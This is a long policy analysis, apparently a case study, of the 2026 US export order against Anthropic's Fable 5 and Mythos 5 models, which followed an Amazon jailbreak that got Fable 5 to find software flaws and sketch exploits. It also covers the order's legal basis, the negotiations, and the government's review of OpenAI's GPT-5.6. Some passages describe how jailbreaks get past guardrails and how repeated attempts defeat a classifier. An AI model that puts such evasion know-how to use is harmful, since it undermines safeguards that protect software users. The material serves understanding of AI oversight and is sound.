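Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for more time and information during the calls, and that Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that President Trump approved the decision.

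More than four hours passed between the 1 pm call and the letter, so the official could fairly speak of "hours" even if Anthropic is right about when the demand came. What officials said in those hours matters more, because a company can't fix a jailbreak that nobody has described to it. The Anthropic source told Axios that the government cited a "national security threat" in the 1 pm call and gave no details. But Amazon had already given Anthropic its findings, and Amodei and his colleagues discussed them with officials that day. Anthropic probably knew roughly what the problem was, but not what else the government had or what fix would satisfy it.

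### Amazon's several roles

Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. It supplies chips and cloud computing that Anthropic uses to train and run its models, and it sells access to those models to its own cloud customers. As a launch partner in Project Glasswing, it also had early access to Mythos.

These ties make it unlikely that Amazon set out to hurt Anthropic. An investor loses money if a company it partly owns has to withdraw its best product, and Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. Jassy reportedly brought up the jailbreak during a call about something else, which also suggests that Amazon had no plan to get the model banned. However, that account comes from people familiar with Amazon, and the company followed the call with a written report. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied any of this. It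 said that governments often "seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that it doesn't share the details.

Amazon, as a cloud provider, could have refused to offer Fable 5, but there is no sign that it threatened to. If it had refused, Anthropic could still have sold the model directly and through Google and Microsoft. Amazon helped bring about a far more severe restriction by going to the government than it could have imposed alone, whether or not it wanted one. It then stepped back from the talks between Anthropic and the administration.

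### Was it a serious bypass?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump and is the White House's former AI "czar", gave the administration's version on X on 13 June. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) both quote from his post. Anthropic had published its own version the night before in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

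| Question | The administration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What did the jailbreak do? | Enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" | Found a few minor flaws that were already known |
| Could other models do the same? | No other model is as capable as Mythos | Yes, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, without a jailbreak |
| What did officials ask for? | A fix, or the model's withdrawal | Withdrawal within 90 minutes, with no details of the threat |
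| Why did Anthropic not agree? | It put a consumer product ahead of safety | A narrow jailbreak doesn't justify recalling a model |

Anthropic showed Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she called the order "misguided". The researchers had used code with publicly catalogued flaws and code in which they had planted flaws. In her view, the model had done what defenders need by repairing faulty code and helping to test the repair, and Anthropic could not prevent this without making the model worse at defence.

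Moussouris was not neutral, since she got the paper from Anthropic and signed an open letter against the order, along with more than 80 other security executives and experts. But she also sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, and Andrew Morris, who founded the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, reached a similar view of the danger. He told the Wall Street Journal that Fable 5 had found bugs in at least four programs but that this was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information".

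There was a bypass, even by Moussouris's account. She told the Washington Examiner that the researchers were trying to get around Fable 5's guardrails and could, in several stages, turn its output into proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates that an attacker could exploit a flaw. The public evidence favours Anthropic on how serious the bypass was. The paper discussed no new flaws in real software, and if GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, the jailbreak gave attackers little they didn't already have.

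However, the paper tested the technique only on known and planted flaws, so it could not show how far a jailbreak would release Mythos's ability to find harder, unknown ones. Officials could reasonably have worried about that risk. The same jailbreak is more dangerous in a stronger model, which partly answers a complaint by the R Street Institute, a think tank, that the government should have treated GPT-5.5 the same way. But neither the government nor Amazon has published evidence that the technique worked on difficult, unknown flaws.

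Anthropic's best argument was that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a new model, since none can prevent every jailbreak. An administration official told Axios that models below Mythos's level were not a national security threat, but that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. That limits the order's implied standard to the strongest models, but it doesn't indicate how resistant to jailbreaks they must be.

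### Earlier mistrust over who had Mythos

The government's trust in Anthropic had declined before Amazon called. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that Anthropic wanted to add to Project Glasswing. Anthropic later disclosed that about 50 more already had access, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*. Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*, citing the same story, reports that Anthropic then took several days to name the additional organisations, which prompted officials to start considering export controls.

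One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Wired identified it as SK Telecom, the country's largest wireless carrier, according to *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* in Tom's Hardware. The company said there was no basis for linking it to China. Anthropic had cut off the carrier's access at the government's request days before the order. An Anthropic spokesperson told Albergotti that officials did not raise Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the export controls.

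The Post also reported that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's report mainly affected the timing of the order. The Post relied on anonymous officials, and Gizmodo pointed out that the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, is also Amazon's executive chairman. Because the story makes Amazon's role look smaller, that connection is a reason to want confirmation from elsewhere, though it isn't evidence that the story is false.

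Officials gave several reasons for the order, and each calls for a different remedy. Anthropic would need better guardrails to deal with a jailbreak and stricter vetting to deal with a suspicious Mythos user, though it had already removed the user in question. An official also told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Anthropic could do little to speed that up. The letter itself cited the danger that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. To comply, a developer needs to know which problem to solve, and on 12 June Anthropic had no clear answer.

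### How the order worked

An export licence is the government's permission to send specified goods, software or technology abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a "deemed export", to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

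BIS normally creates a new licence requirement by publishing a proposed rule and inviting comments. It can instead impose one on a single company, effective immediately, by sending it a private "is informed" letter. BIS has regularly sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because it applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including in the United States.

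Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the two main provisions that Commerce cited:

- Section 744.22 of the regulations covers exports for military intelligence purposes to users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The letter nevertheless restricted all foreign nationals, so it treated a Canadian accountant like a Russian spy, and it did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.
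- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 act, allows "interim controls" on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It seems to suit a broad restriction better, but an export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before, so there was no precedent for how far it reaches.

The letter required a licence to export or re-export either model or to transfer it to a foreign person inside the country, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. It did not order Anthropic to cut off Americans, but customers could open an account without giving their nationality, as the R Street Institute explained. Checking users' locations would not have been enough, because anyone can hide their location with a commercial VPN, a service that routes internet traffic through another country. The order also covered foreign nationals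 in San Francisco, including some of Anthropic's own engineers. Anthropic could have built a system to verify every user's nationality, but not in one evening, and every foreign user it missed could have counted as a violation.

Mythos 5 had far fewer users, and Anthropic knew which organisations they worked for, but it would still have had to find out which of those organisations' employees were foreign. The restriction on Anthropic's own staff was also awkward for the government because, as University of Minnesota law professor Rozenshtein noted, it could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

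### Is using a hosted model an export?

When someone in Paris sends Fable 5 a question, the model's weights stay on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, and only the answer goes to Paris. The legal dispute is about whether Anthropic exports anything by sending that answer.

The best argument that it hasn't comes from BIS's past interpretations. A deemed export requires a company to "release" technology. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The agency has also classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled US technology remotely. That suggests many lawmakers thought existing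 law did not cover remote use, although legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt.

The government's most promising argument concerns Fable 5's answers. The regulations define technology to include "information necessary" to develop or use other controlled items, and some software for carrying out cyberattacks is controlled. If Fable 5 writes a working attack for someone in another country, that information has left the United States, wherever the weights are. Commerce can't inspect each answer in advance, so it could argue that it has to restrict access to the whole model until the guardrails are reliable. The better the guardrails work, the weaker the argument for a complete ban, so the legal case would depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

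Harvard Law Review objects that the letter required a licence for the models, not their answers, and did not identify any controlled items the answers would help someone build. An answer nobody has requested yet is also only potential access, which BIS has said is not a release.

Commerce could also argue that access amounts to a release because it makes distillation possible. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek train their own models on its models' answers. But the regulations exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though engineers can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If that slow and difficult copying doesn't turn object code into a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should do so for a chatbot's answers.

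The order had a stronger legal basis for covering Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because giving someone the weights probably does release the technology. But BIS still had no standing rule to rely on, because in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the Biden administration's rule that had put model weights on the control list.

Anthropic had another possible defence, an exception for software that is already widely disseminated, which reflects the constitutional protection of free speech. The exception is harder to apply to Fable 5 because the public could use the model but never received a copy. It is also in tension with the argument that users don't receive the model at all, though lawyers often make conflicting arguments in the alternative.

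Legal commentators were mostly sceptical. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein called the authority plausible, but he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter. The evidence now available supports restricting the weights, and perhaps some dangerous answers, much better than it supports banning ordinary use by all foreigners.

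Anthropic could not safely rely on these legal doubts on 12 June. Ignoring the letter would have preserved its sales if it was right about the law, but it would have faced criminal charges if it was wrong. It obeyed within five hours while publicly disagreeing.

### Questions in Congress and a customer's lawsuit

House members from both parties wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 18 June asking for the order's legal and technical basis, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, answered some of the same questions at a budget hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which S&P Global (2026) reported on 17 July.

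Kessler testified that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments examine companies' applications for export licences, but BIS doesn't need their formal approval to impose a licence requirement through an "is informed" letter.

When Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, asked about Jassy's reported conversations with officials, Kessler would not confirm them. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he replied, but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body.

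That answer doesn't fully explain the timing. Officials received Amazon's report on Thursday night and the letter went out the next afternoon, so any new evaluation prompted by the jailbreak must have taken less than a day. If the evaluation was older, it is unclear why the government let the launch go ahead. The center had an agreement to test Anthropic's models before release, and Anthropic says the government raised no objection to Fable 5. Kessler's account also differs from Sacks's, in which a warning from a trusted partner led directly to the request and then to the order.

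Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler said he expected more rules on releasing advanced models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary testing process in Trump's June executive order. The R Street Institute had pointed out that the same executive order rules out mandatory licensing for advanced models.

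Anthropic negotiated with the government, but its customer Legion LegalTech sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion, a US company that had built its legal software on Fable 5, asked a judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026), and planned to request an injunction to block its enforcement in the meantime. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order exceeded the government's powers under the 2018 act. It also argued that access to a hosted model is not a release, and that the model and its answers are informational materials, which US sanctions law protects from government restrictions.

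Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the restrictions and access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, as saying the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Because the lawsuit ended early, no judge ruled on whether using a hosted model is an export, and Commerce remains free to send a similar letter to another developer.

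## The terms on which Fable 5 returned

Anthropic got Fable 5 back on sale by negotiating with the Commerce Department, which withdrew its order on 30 June 2026, 18 days after issuing it. Anthropic added a guardrail to block the technique Amazon had reported and made several promises about working with the government. Most of the promises extended things it already did or had publicly asked for, but the guardrail was a real concession, because Anthropic still maintained that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work.

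### From impasse to partial reopening

The order had not specified a remedy, so the two sides first had to agree on what was wrong. They did not agree when Anthropic met staff from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on Monday 15 June, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dialling in from the G7 summit in France. According to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*, which summarises a Wired report, Commerce was willing to restore Fable 5 for consumers if Anthropic resolved the jailbreak concerns, but the two sides disagreed about whether those concerns were valid.

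They never had to settle that argument. Anthropic could block the technique without admitting that it was dangerous, and eventually did.

The talks continued daily for the next two weeks. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer, met Lutnick and other senior officials. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) cites people familiar with the talks, who said that officials had promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic dealt with the security concerns, and that Amodei had reduced friction by taking a hands-off role. These sources are anonymous, but Lutnick did address his next letter to Brown.

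In that letter, dated 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for some trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number at more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to these organisations' foreign employees, or to its own. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing earlier in the month, and any foreign firms among them still had to wait.

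The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so the government let Anthropic bring back Mythos 5, which has no cyber guardrails, before Fable 5, which has them. This makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who was using the model. A vetted organisation does not need to jailbreak Mythos 5 for cyber work, whereas the safety of a public product depends on its guardrails.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his post on X, which cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", or the risk that a controlled item reaches someone who should not have it. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's services the next day, and to those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft soon after.

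Lutnick's explanation doesn't fit the known remedy very well. The order cited the danger of foreign military intelligence services using the models, but Anthropic announced no new checks on its users' nationality. A foreign agent who could open an account on 9 June could presumably still do so on 1 July. The main public change was to what Fable 5 would do for such a person. Fox Business noted that it wasn't immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

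### What Anthropic agreed to

Frenkel and Swanson, who saw the 30 June letter, reported in The New York Times that Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to three steps. The company would proactively detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols and standards for these and future models, and tell the government about malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) gives the same list, based on a Reuters report. As reported, none of the steps includes a number or a deadline.

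Anthropic published a longer list on the same day. The company said its commitments combined existing work with new proposals, but it did not label each one as existing or new. The table sorts the terms from both lists.

| Term | Who stated it | New or not |
|---|---|---|
| Block the technique Amazon reported | Anthropic | New concession |
| Detect and address security risks proactively | Commerce | Existing practice |
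| Give the government early access to important new models | Anthropic | Existing practice, to be expanded |
| Let the government test guardrails before release, with help from Anthropic's staff | Anthropic | Partly new |
| Report malicious activity and significant jailbreaks | Both | Partly new; includes sharing threat reports before publication |
| Provide teams and computing power for joint research | Anthropic | New in scale, but with no amount stated |
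| Work on protocols and standards for future models | Both | Something Anthropic wanted, though it could become a large concession |
| Develop a voluntary standard for the whole industry | Anthropic | Something Anthropic already wanted |

Anthropic had worked with the government on testing models before release for nearly two years. Its launch announcement of 9 June, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), said that it was releasing Mythos 5 in collaboration with the government. Early access was therefore not much of a concession. The promise of staff and computing power could be a significant one, since both were scarce at Anthropic, but outsiders cannot tell without knowing how much it offered.

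Anthropic had also asked for common rules before the negotiations. In a statement on 12 June, it said that the government should "have the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a transparent and fair statutory process (S&P Global, 2026). A rule for every developer would also have put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than a condition it had to meet alone. Instead of a statutory process, Anthropic got a private letter and a promise to work on a standard that other companies could decline to adopt.

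The promise about future models is the hardest to assess. In the 26 June letter, Lutnick described it as covering "protocols and standards and releases". If this means regular meetings, Anthropic has conceded little, but if the company has to wait for consent before every major release, the government has obtained by letter something close to the mandatory licensing that Trump's executive order ruled out. Lutnick wrote in his post that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", which suggests he saw approval as part of the process. Anthropic mentioned only testing, sharing information and voluntary standards.

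Lutnick also warned that Commerce "reserves the right to reevaluate the decisions made in this letter" if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Circumstances can change without Anthropic doing anything wrong, for instance if someone discovers a worse jailbreak. The warning probably added no legal power, because BIS had already shown it was prepared to impose controls overnight. But it gave Anthropic a reason to interpret its vague promises broadly.

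### The new classifier and its costs

Amazon's report described Fable 5 identifying several flaws and showing how to exploit one. Anthropic worked with the government and trained a safety classifier to block this behaviour. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

That figure covers only one technique, and an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past the classifier, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and dozens of blocked requests from one account would be a useful warning for Anthropic's monitoring. Still, a 99% block rate protects much less against a persistent attacker than a casual one.

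Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, but that model could also do what Amazon reported Fable 5 doing. Anthropic tested less capable models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one demonstration of an exploit.

The classifier therefore sends an attacker looking for the flaws in the report from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, which can also find them. It adds protection only where Fable 5 could find something that Opus 4.8 could not, and Amazon had not tested for this in its paper. If Anthropic's results are right, the classifier helped end the dispute more than it helped prevent the kind of attack that started it.

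The new classifier mainly inconvenienced programmers. Anthropic warned that it would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not estimate how much more often. Within days, some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse, with more restrictions on coding and blocks on basic biology questions, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The new classifier could explain the coding complaints but probably not the biology ones, because Fable 5 had blocked almost all biology queries since its launch.

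CAISI's researchers tested the guardrails from before and after the change. Anthropic wrote that the researchers agree the guardrails "are extraordinarily strong", but this is the company's summary of its regulator's opinion, and it doesn't include the test results. The wording seems to cover both versions. If CAISI thought highly of the original guardrails, the government's testers had a better opinion of them than the order implied. Strong guardrails can still have one serious gap, so this wouldn't prove that the order was a mistake, but it would make it harder to argue that Fable 5 had to be offline while Anthropic closed the gap.

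### How much commercial pressure was Anthropic under?

The legal order is enough to explain the shutdown, because even a company with no rivals would have faced criminal penalties for ignoring it. Competition can explain only how quickly Anthropic settled and what it was willing to give up.

Anthropic had one obvious reason to hurry, because it was preparing to list its shares and wanted to do so before OpenAI. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) argues that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed the share sale, as could the risk that the government might switch off Anthropic's models at will. This is a reasonable inference, since few investors would ignore such a risk, but the anonymous accounts of the talks don't connect the share sale to any particular term.

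Evidence that rivals were taking customers is weaker. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says that paying customers go elsewhere while a model is frozen and that the competitive gap widens every day. It gives no figures, and there appear to be no public figures for the revenue or customers Anthropic lost.

The losses may have been modest. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses depended on it, and Anthropic could still sell Opus 4.8. Its main rivals also had difficulties. OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the government, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its planned June launch, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). The pressure would have increased in July, when OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 more widely.

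The terms required little of Anthropic, which is enough to explain why it agreed, even without strong competition. A developer should accept a condition when meeting it costs less than holding out. Anthropic had to provide a classifier, some staff and computing power, and promises that overlapped with its existing work. Even a small daily loss from keeping Fable 5 unavailable would have exceeded the expense fairly soon. Anthropic couldn't choose the return date anyway, because it had to train the classifier and the government then had to be satisfied with it.

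Competition had a more visible effect on what subscribers paid. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic postponed its plan to charge subscribers separately for it. They could use the model for up to half of their weekly usage limits until 7 July, a deadline Anthropic then extended to 12 July. From 20 July it included Fable 5 in its Max and Team Premium plans, again for half of the limits. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, Willison (2026) attributed the change to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol, arguing that people wouldn't pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without Anthropic's best model. Willison was commenting from outside the company, but the timing supports the argument, since OpenAI had released its model widely by then.

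### Pressure on the government

The government also had reasons to settle, which may help explain why it accepted so little. The ban took Mythos 5 away from people who were using AI to repair software, while attackers kept the tools they already had. More than 100 security researchers objected publicly, according to Cyber Security News (2026). The 26 June reopening gave access to cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, the people most affected by the loss of access. That fits the researchers' argument, but officials did not say the researchers had persuaded them.

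Allied leaders criticised the restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported that on 14 June the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said they showed the danger of relying too heavily on a few American providers. At the G7 summit three days later, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, welcomed the US government's recognition that advanced models could be dangerous but called its reaction "strictly nationalist". According to Newsday (2026), Macron warned that American AI companies could lose value if they abruptly cut off access, and promised more money for France's AI industry.

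Delegates at the summit also discussed an exemption for "trusted partners", which could have been countries or companies. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) cites three unnamed diplomats on the idea, one of whom said that delegates had raised it mainly with Lutnick. The European Union had a particular grievance because Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiations, and the order ended that offer within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

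These governments got Fable 5 back when everyone else did, but they obtained little for themselves. The organisations approved on 26 June were all American. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, went to Washington to sign the declaration of Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on AI supply chains. His main request was guaranteed access to American chips and models. He did not get even an informal guarantee, according to *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026).

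Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch". Reiners considers that fear overblown, because the administration was reacting hastily to a reported jailbreak with the only tool available, and could coerce its allies in ways less damaging to American companies. This argument about motive is persuasive, but a European hospital or bank loses access whether or not Washington intended to coerce anyone. By October the EU and Canada were looking for ways to bargain together and for alternatives to American AI.

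Fear of falling behind China is another plausible reason for the reversal. The Next Web reported that several outlets had cited it, along with industry criticism, but noted that this was analysis, not an official explanation. The official statements were more general, with Lutnick writing of strengthening "America's leadership in AI". The administration had used a similar argument in 2025, when it relaxed controls on Nvidia's chips for China to avoid giving the market to Huawei. Anthropic's finding that Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws also made the ban look less useful, because a US order to Anthropic could not stop people in China from using a Chinese model.

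The government's legal position was another weakness. Legion LegalTech, a customer, had sued only three days before the partial reopening, and a ruling in its favour would have made the threat of another order much less credible. Commerce avoided that risk by settling first. It had not abandoned its legal theory, however. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes wording from the 26 June letter that still treated foreign employees' access as a "deemed export". The timing suggests that the lawsuit may have influenced Lutnick, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

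### Did the terms affect later releases?

On 24 July, six weeks after the order, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 with looser guardrails for the public. Ordinary users can use it to look for flaws in source code, but not to test whether they can break into systems or to write exploits. Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5* reports that the model came close to Mythos 5 in one of Anthropic's tests of identifying flaws, but was far behind it at developing exploits. Anthropic expected the cyber classifiers on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5.

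Amazon's researchers had mostly got Fable 5 to find flaws. By late July Anthropic was openly selling a model that would find them without a jailbreak, and in September it allowed Fable 5.1 to do the same. Commerce did not reimpose the controls. Officials may have come to accept Anthropic's view that finding flaws is mostly defensive, or they may always have worried more about exploits. Either way, the strict treatment of flaw-finding that Anthropic accepted in June did not become a lasting standard for its public models.

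The government kept its influence longer over the models with fewer guardrails. Anthropic worked with the government to develop a programme giving vetted biologists access to Mythos 5.1, and to enrol the first participants. In September, Anthropic launched the model for a set of US organisations only, and said it was coordinating with the government to add others, including foreign partners, as quickly as possible.

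Anthropic did not say that the June commitments required it to keep foreign organisations waiting. It had consulted officials about Mythos users before the order, but the earlier list that the administration approved had included many organisations abroad. Commerce had withdrawn the licence requirement for Mythos 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic mentioned no new one for Mythos 5.1, so apparently no published order required the wait.

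## Government requests that were not orders

In late June 2026, while Claude Fable 5 was still offline, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed, although no law required it to. Officials were still writing the rules for a voluntary review process that President Trump had called for on 2 June, ten days before the order against Anthropic. They finished the rules in August but have not published them.

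### What the executive order provides for

In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump told officials to design classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director and others. Only hacking ability counts, so the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers.

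Developers may ask the government whether a model they are working on qualifies. If it does, they may give officials access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", whom the company and the government select together. Under the order's wording, the public could wait longer than 30 days, because the trusted partners may get the model first. Press reports usually describe the period as 30 days before public release instead.

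The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days to set this up. The Commerce Department, which runs the testing body CAISI, got only an advisory role. Commerce had announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as recently as May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Officials later told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews while they implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

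The order contains no provision for a bad test result. A developer doesn't have to fix what the testers find, or even wait for them to finish. Under one clause, nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance, and Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have imposed either without a statute to rely on. But another clause preserves agencies' existing powers, and Commerce used one of these against Anthropic. An official who dislikes a test result can therefore either ask the developer to change its plans or try to act under a different law.

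### A shorter review and unpublished rules

Trump had been due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, saying he did not like "certain aspects". The delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). A leaked draft had allowed 90 days for the review instead of 30. The lobbying probably helped shorten the period, but the signed order kept the review process.

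A White House official told Axios that the framework was complete by the August deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through it with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft (Forlini, *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026), and there is no sign that the White House has released it since.

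What outsiders know comes mostly from people who attended the August briefings and spoke to Axios. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports these terms:

- A covered model is closed, meaning that its developer does not publish the weights. It also has state-of-the-art abilities and poses national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define either.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review.
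- During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on staff access and detailed logs of who uses it.
- Nothing in the framework restricts open models once their developers have released them.

Excluding open models is odd for a security policy, because review before release is most useful for models that nobody can withdraw afterwards.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the public version. Testing a nearly finished model, with its guardrails in place, is more informative than testing an early one, but it leaves less time to fix serious problems before the planned launch.

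Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, while smaller developers and those that publish their weights objected. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, described a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups that wanted the White House to publish the framework. Many companies with less advanced models will probably not need a review, so the secrecy may not affect them much for now. A small company that is catching up has more reason to complain, because it can't plan for a secret threshold.

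### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and Altman discussed it at the White House in early June. The company knew it might have to stagger the release but did not expect severe restrictions, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Then the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked it to release the model first to a few government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

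Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that in practice OpenAI sent officials names and they gave feedback. About 20 companies got access on 26 June. OpenAI's own announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), was milder than Altman's memo, describing partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

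The preview covered three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. Unless Terra was much better than GPT-5.5 at hacking, the restriction was broader than the security concern required.

Sol's results explain why officials were worried. On ExploitBench, the test of turning known flaws into working attacks, it was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. OpenAI also tested Sol on Firefox and on Chromium, the software underlying Google's Chrome, where it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete attack by itself. OpenAI rated all three models "High" in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, one level below "Critical".

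OpenAI trained the models to refuse prohibited requests and used classifiers to check answers as the models generated them. In higher-risk cases, the system could pause an answer while a larger model checked the whole conversation to determine whether to withhold that answer. OpenAI also looked for patterns in each account's activity. Before the launch, it used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of computing on one AI chip) for automated attacks to find universal jailbreaks. It planned to continue testing with human experts during the preview.

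### What changed before the general release

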